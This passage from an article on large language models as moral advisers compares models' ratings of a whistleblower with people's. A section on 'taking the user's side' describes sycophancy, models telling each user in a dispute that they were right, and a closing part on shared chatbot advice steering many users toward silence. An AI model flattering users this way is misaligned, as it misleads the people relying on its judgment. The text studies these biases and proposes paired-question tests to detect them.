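Judged by character ratings alone, the models look human. Their average ratings for the four versions of the story had a correlation of between 0.90 and 0.95 with those of the smaller group. But four averages are very few, and a high correlation can hide a large mistake. Llama's was 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically. The ratings of motives differed more clearly. The table shows how the average rating changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent:

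| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

When Bauer reported the fraud, people thought Bauer was more dutiful and a little more hostile towards the colleague, but no more eager to help others. Every model rated Bauer as more eager to help. In four of the five models, hostility was also less strongly related to the judgment of Bauer's character than it was for people.

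The story doesn't reveal why Bauer reported the fraud, so the people may have been too suspicious, and we can't say that the models made the error. The difference would matter in a new case where the whistleblower really does want revenge. A model that gives little weight to hostility might then praise someone whom most people would criticise, even though a test limited to character ratings had shown no problem. Wu and Dreher didn't test this prediction.

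They also used only one story, in English, and did not register their analysis in advance. Many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can weaken the measured link between motives and character. The models may simply use rating scales differently than people do, but that wouldn't easily explain why reporting raised the "wish to help" rating in every model and left it unchanged in people.

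### Taking the user's side

Answer ratings can also reward a model for agreeing with the user, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. Oh and Demberg attribute it to training that encourages replies to match users' beliefs. The risk is especially high in moral advice, because the user is often a party to the dispute and supplies the only account of what happened.

Strangers on Reddit can tell the brother that he was wrong to stay in bed, and they lose nothing if he is offended. A contractor who rates replies to him may prefer a gentle one that points out how tired he was. If the model learns to excuse users, it will predictably be more lenient than the forum, even if the contractors would have condemned the brother if asked to judge the case.

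Flattery is easy to confuse with the yes–no bias. If the brother asks, "Was I wrong to stay in bed?", a model might answer "no" to please him or because it tends to say "no". A researcher should also ask, "Was I right to stay in bed?" A flattering model will now answer "yes", while a model with only a yes–no bias will still answer "no". The researcher can then present the same facts with the sister as the user. If the model tells the brother that he did nothing wrong but tells the sister that he did, it is siding with the user.

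A forum's verdict is only a crowd judgment. Reddit users may be too harsh, and a model's disagreement with them could reflect something they missed. But if a model agrees with both the brother and the sister, one of its judgments must be wrong, unless their stories differ in some way that matters.

### One adviser for many people

Biased advice does more harm when people follow it, and there is some evidence that they do. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites research by Sebastian Krügel and others which suggests that ChatGPT's advice can strongly affect how users think about moral questions without their knowing. It also says ChatGPT receives about one billion user messages a day, though only some of those would have been about right and wrong. Dolan mentions another study, in which people rated a model's moral advice as slightly more trustworthy and correct than an expert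 ethicist's.

People don't accept such advice blindly. In *A moral Turing test*, 153 participants read moral judgments by people and by two GPT-3.5 models and guessed who had written each one. Whether they agreed with a judgment depended partly on whether they believed it came from a machine. Those models are far older than the ones people use now. Maier also told Dolan that his team had studied only the advice, not how users react to it, so nobody can yet say how many people have decided not to get involved in something because a chatbot's answer leaned towards "no".

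If people do follow the advice, a shared adviser can do more harm than many separate ones with the same error rate. Suppose five nurses each notice that a colleague is falsifying records, and a single report would stop it. Each asks a different friend, and each friend independently has a 60% chance of advising silence. If the nurses follow the advice, all five stay silent only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If they instead all ask the same chatbot in similar words, it also advises silence in 60% of such situations, but it gives all five the same answer. As a result, 60% of the time nobody reports the colleague.

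A second opinion also helps less when the advice comes from a chatbot. A nurse who doubts her friend's advice can ask someone else, who may well disagree. If she asks the chatbot again, or asks a colleague who has just consulted it, she will probably get the same answer and feel more certain of it. The yes–no bias makes the advice somewhat less uniform, since one nurse may ask "Should I report her?" and another "Should I keep quiet?" But if most nurses ask the first question, the preferences for inaction and for "no" will both favour silence.

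A developer can correct a model's uniform error for every user at once, whereas no one could retrain a million human advisers. To find the error, the developer has to ask the model paired questions and compare the replies, because each user sees only one reply, which looks sensible on its own.
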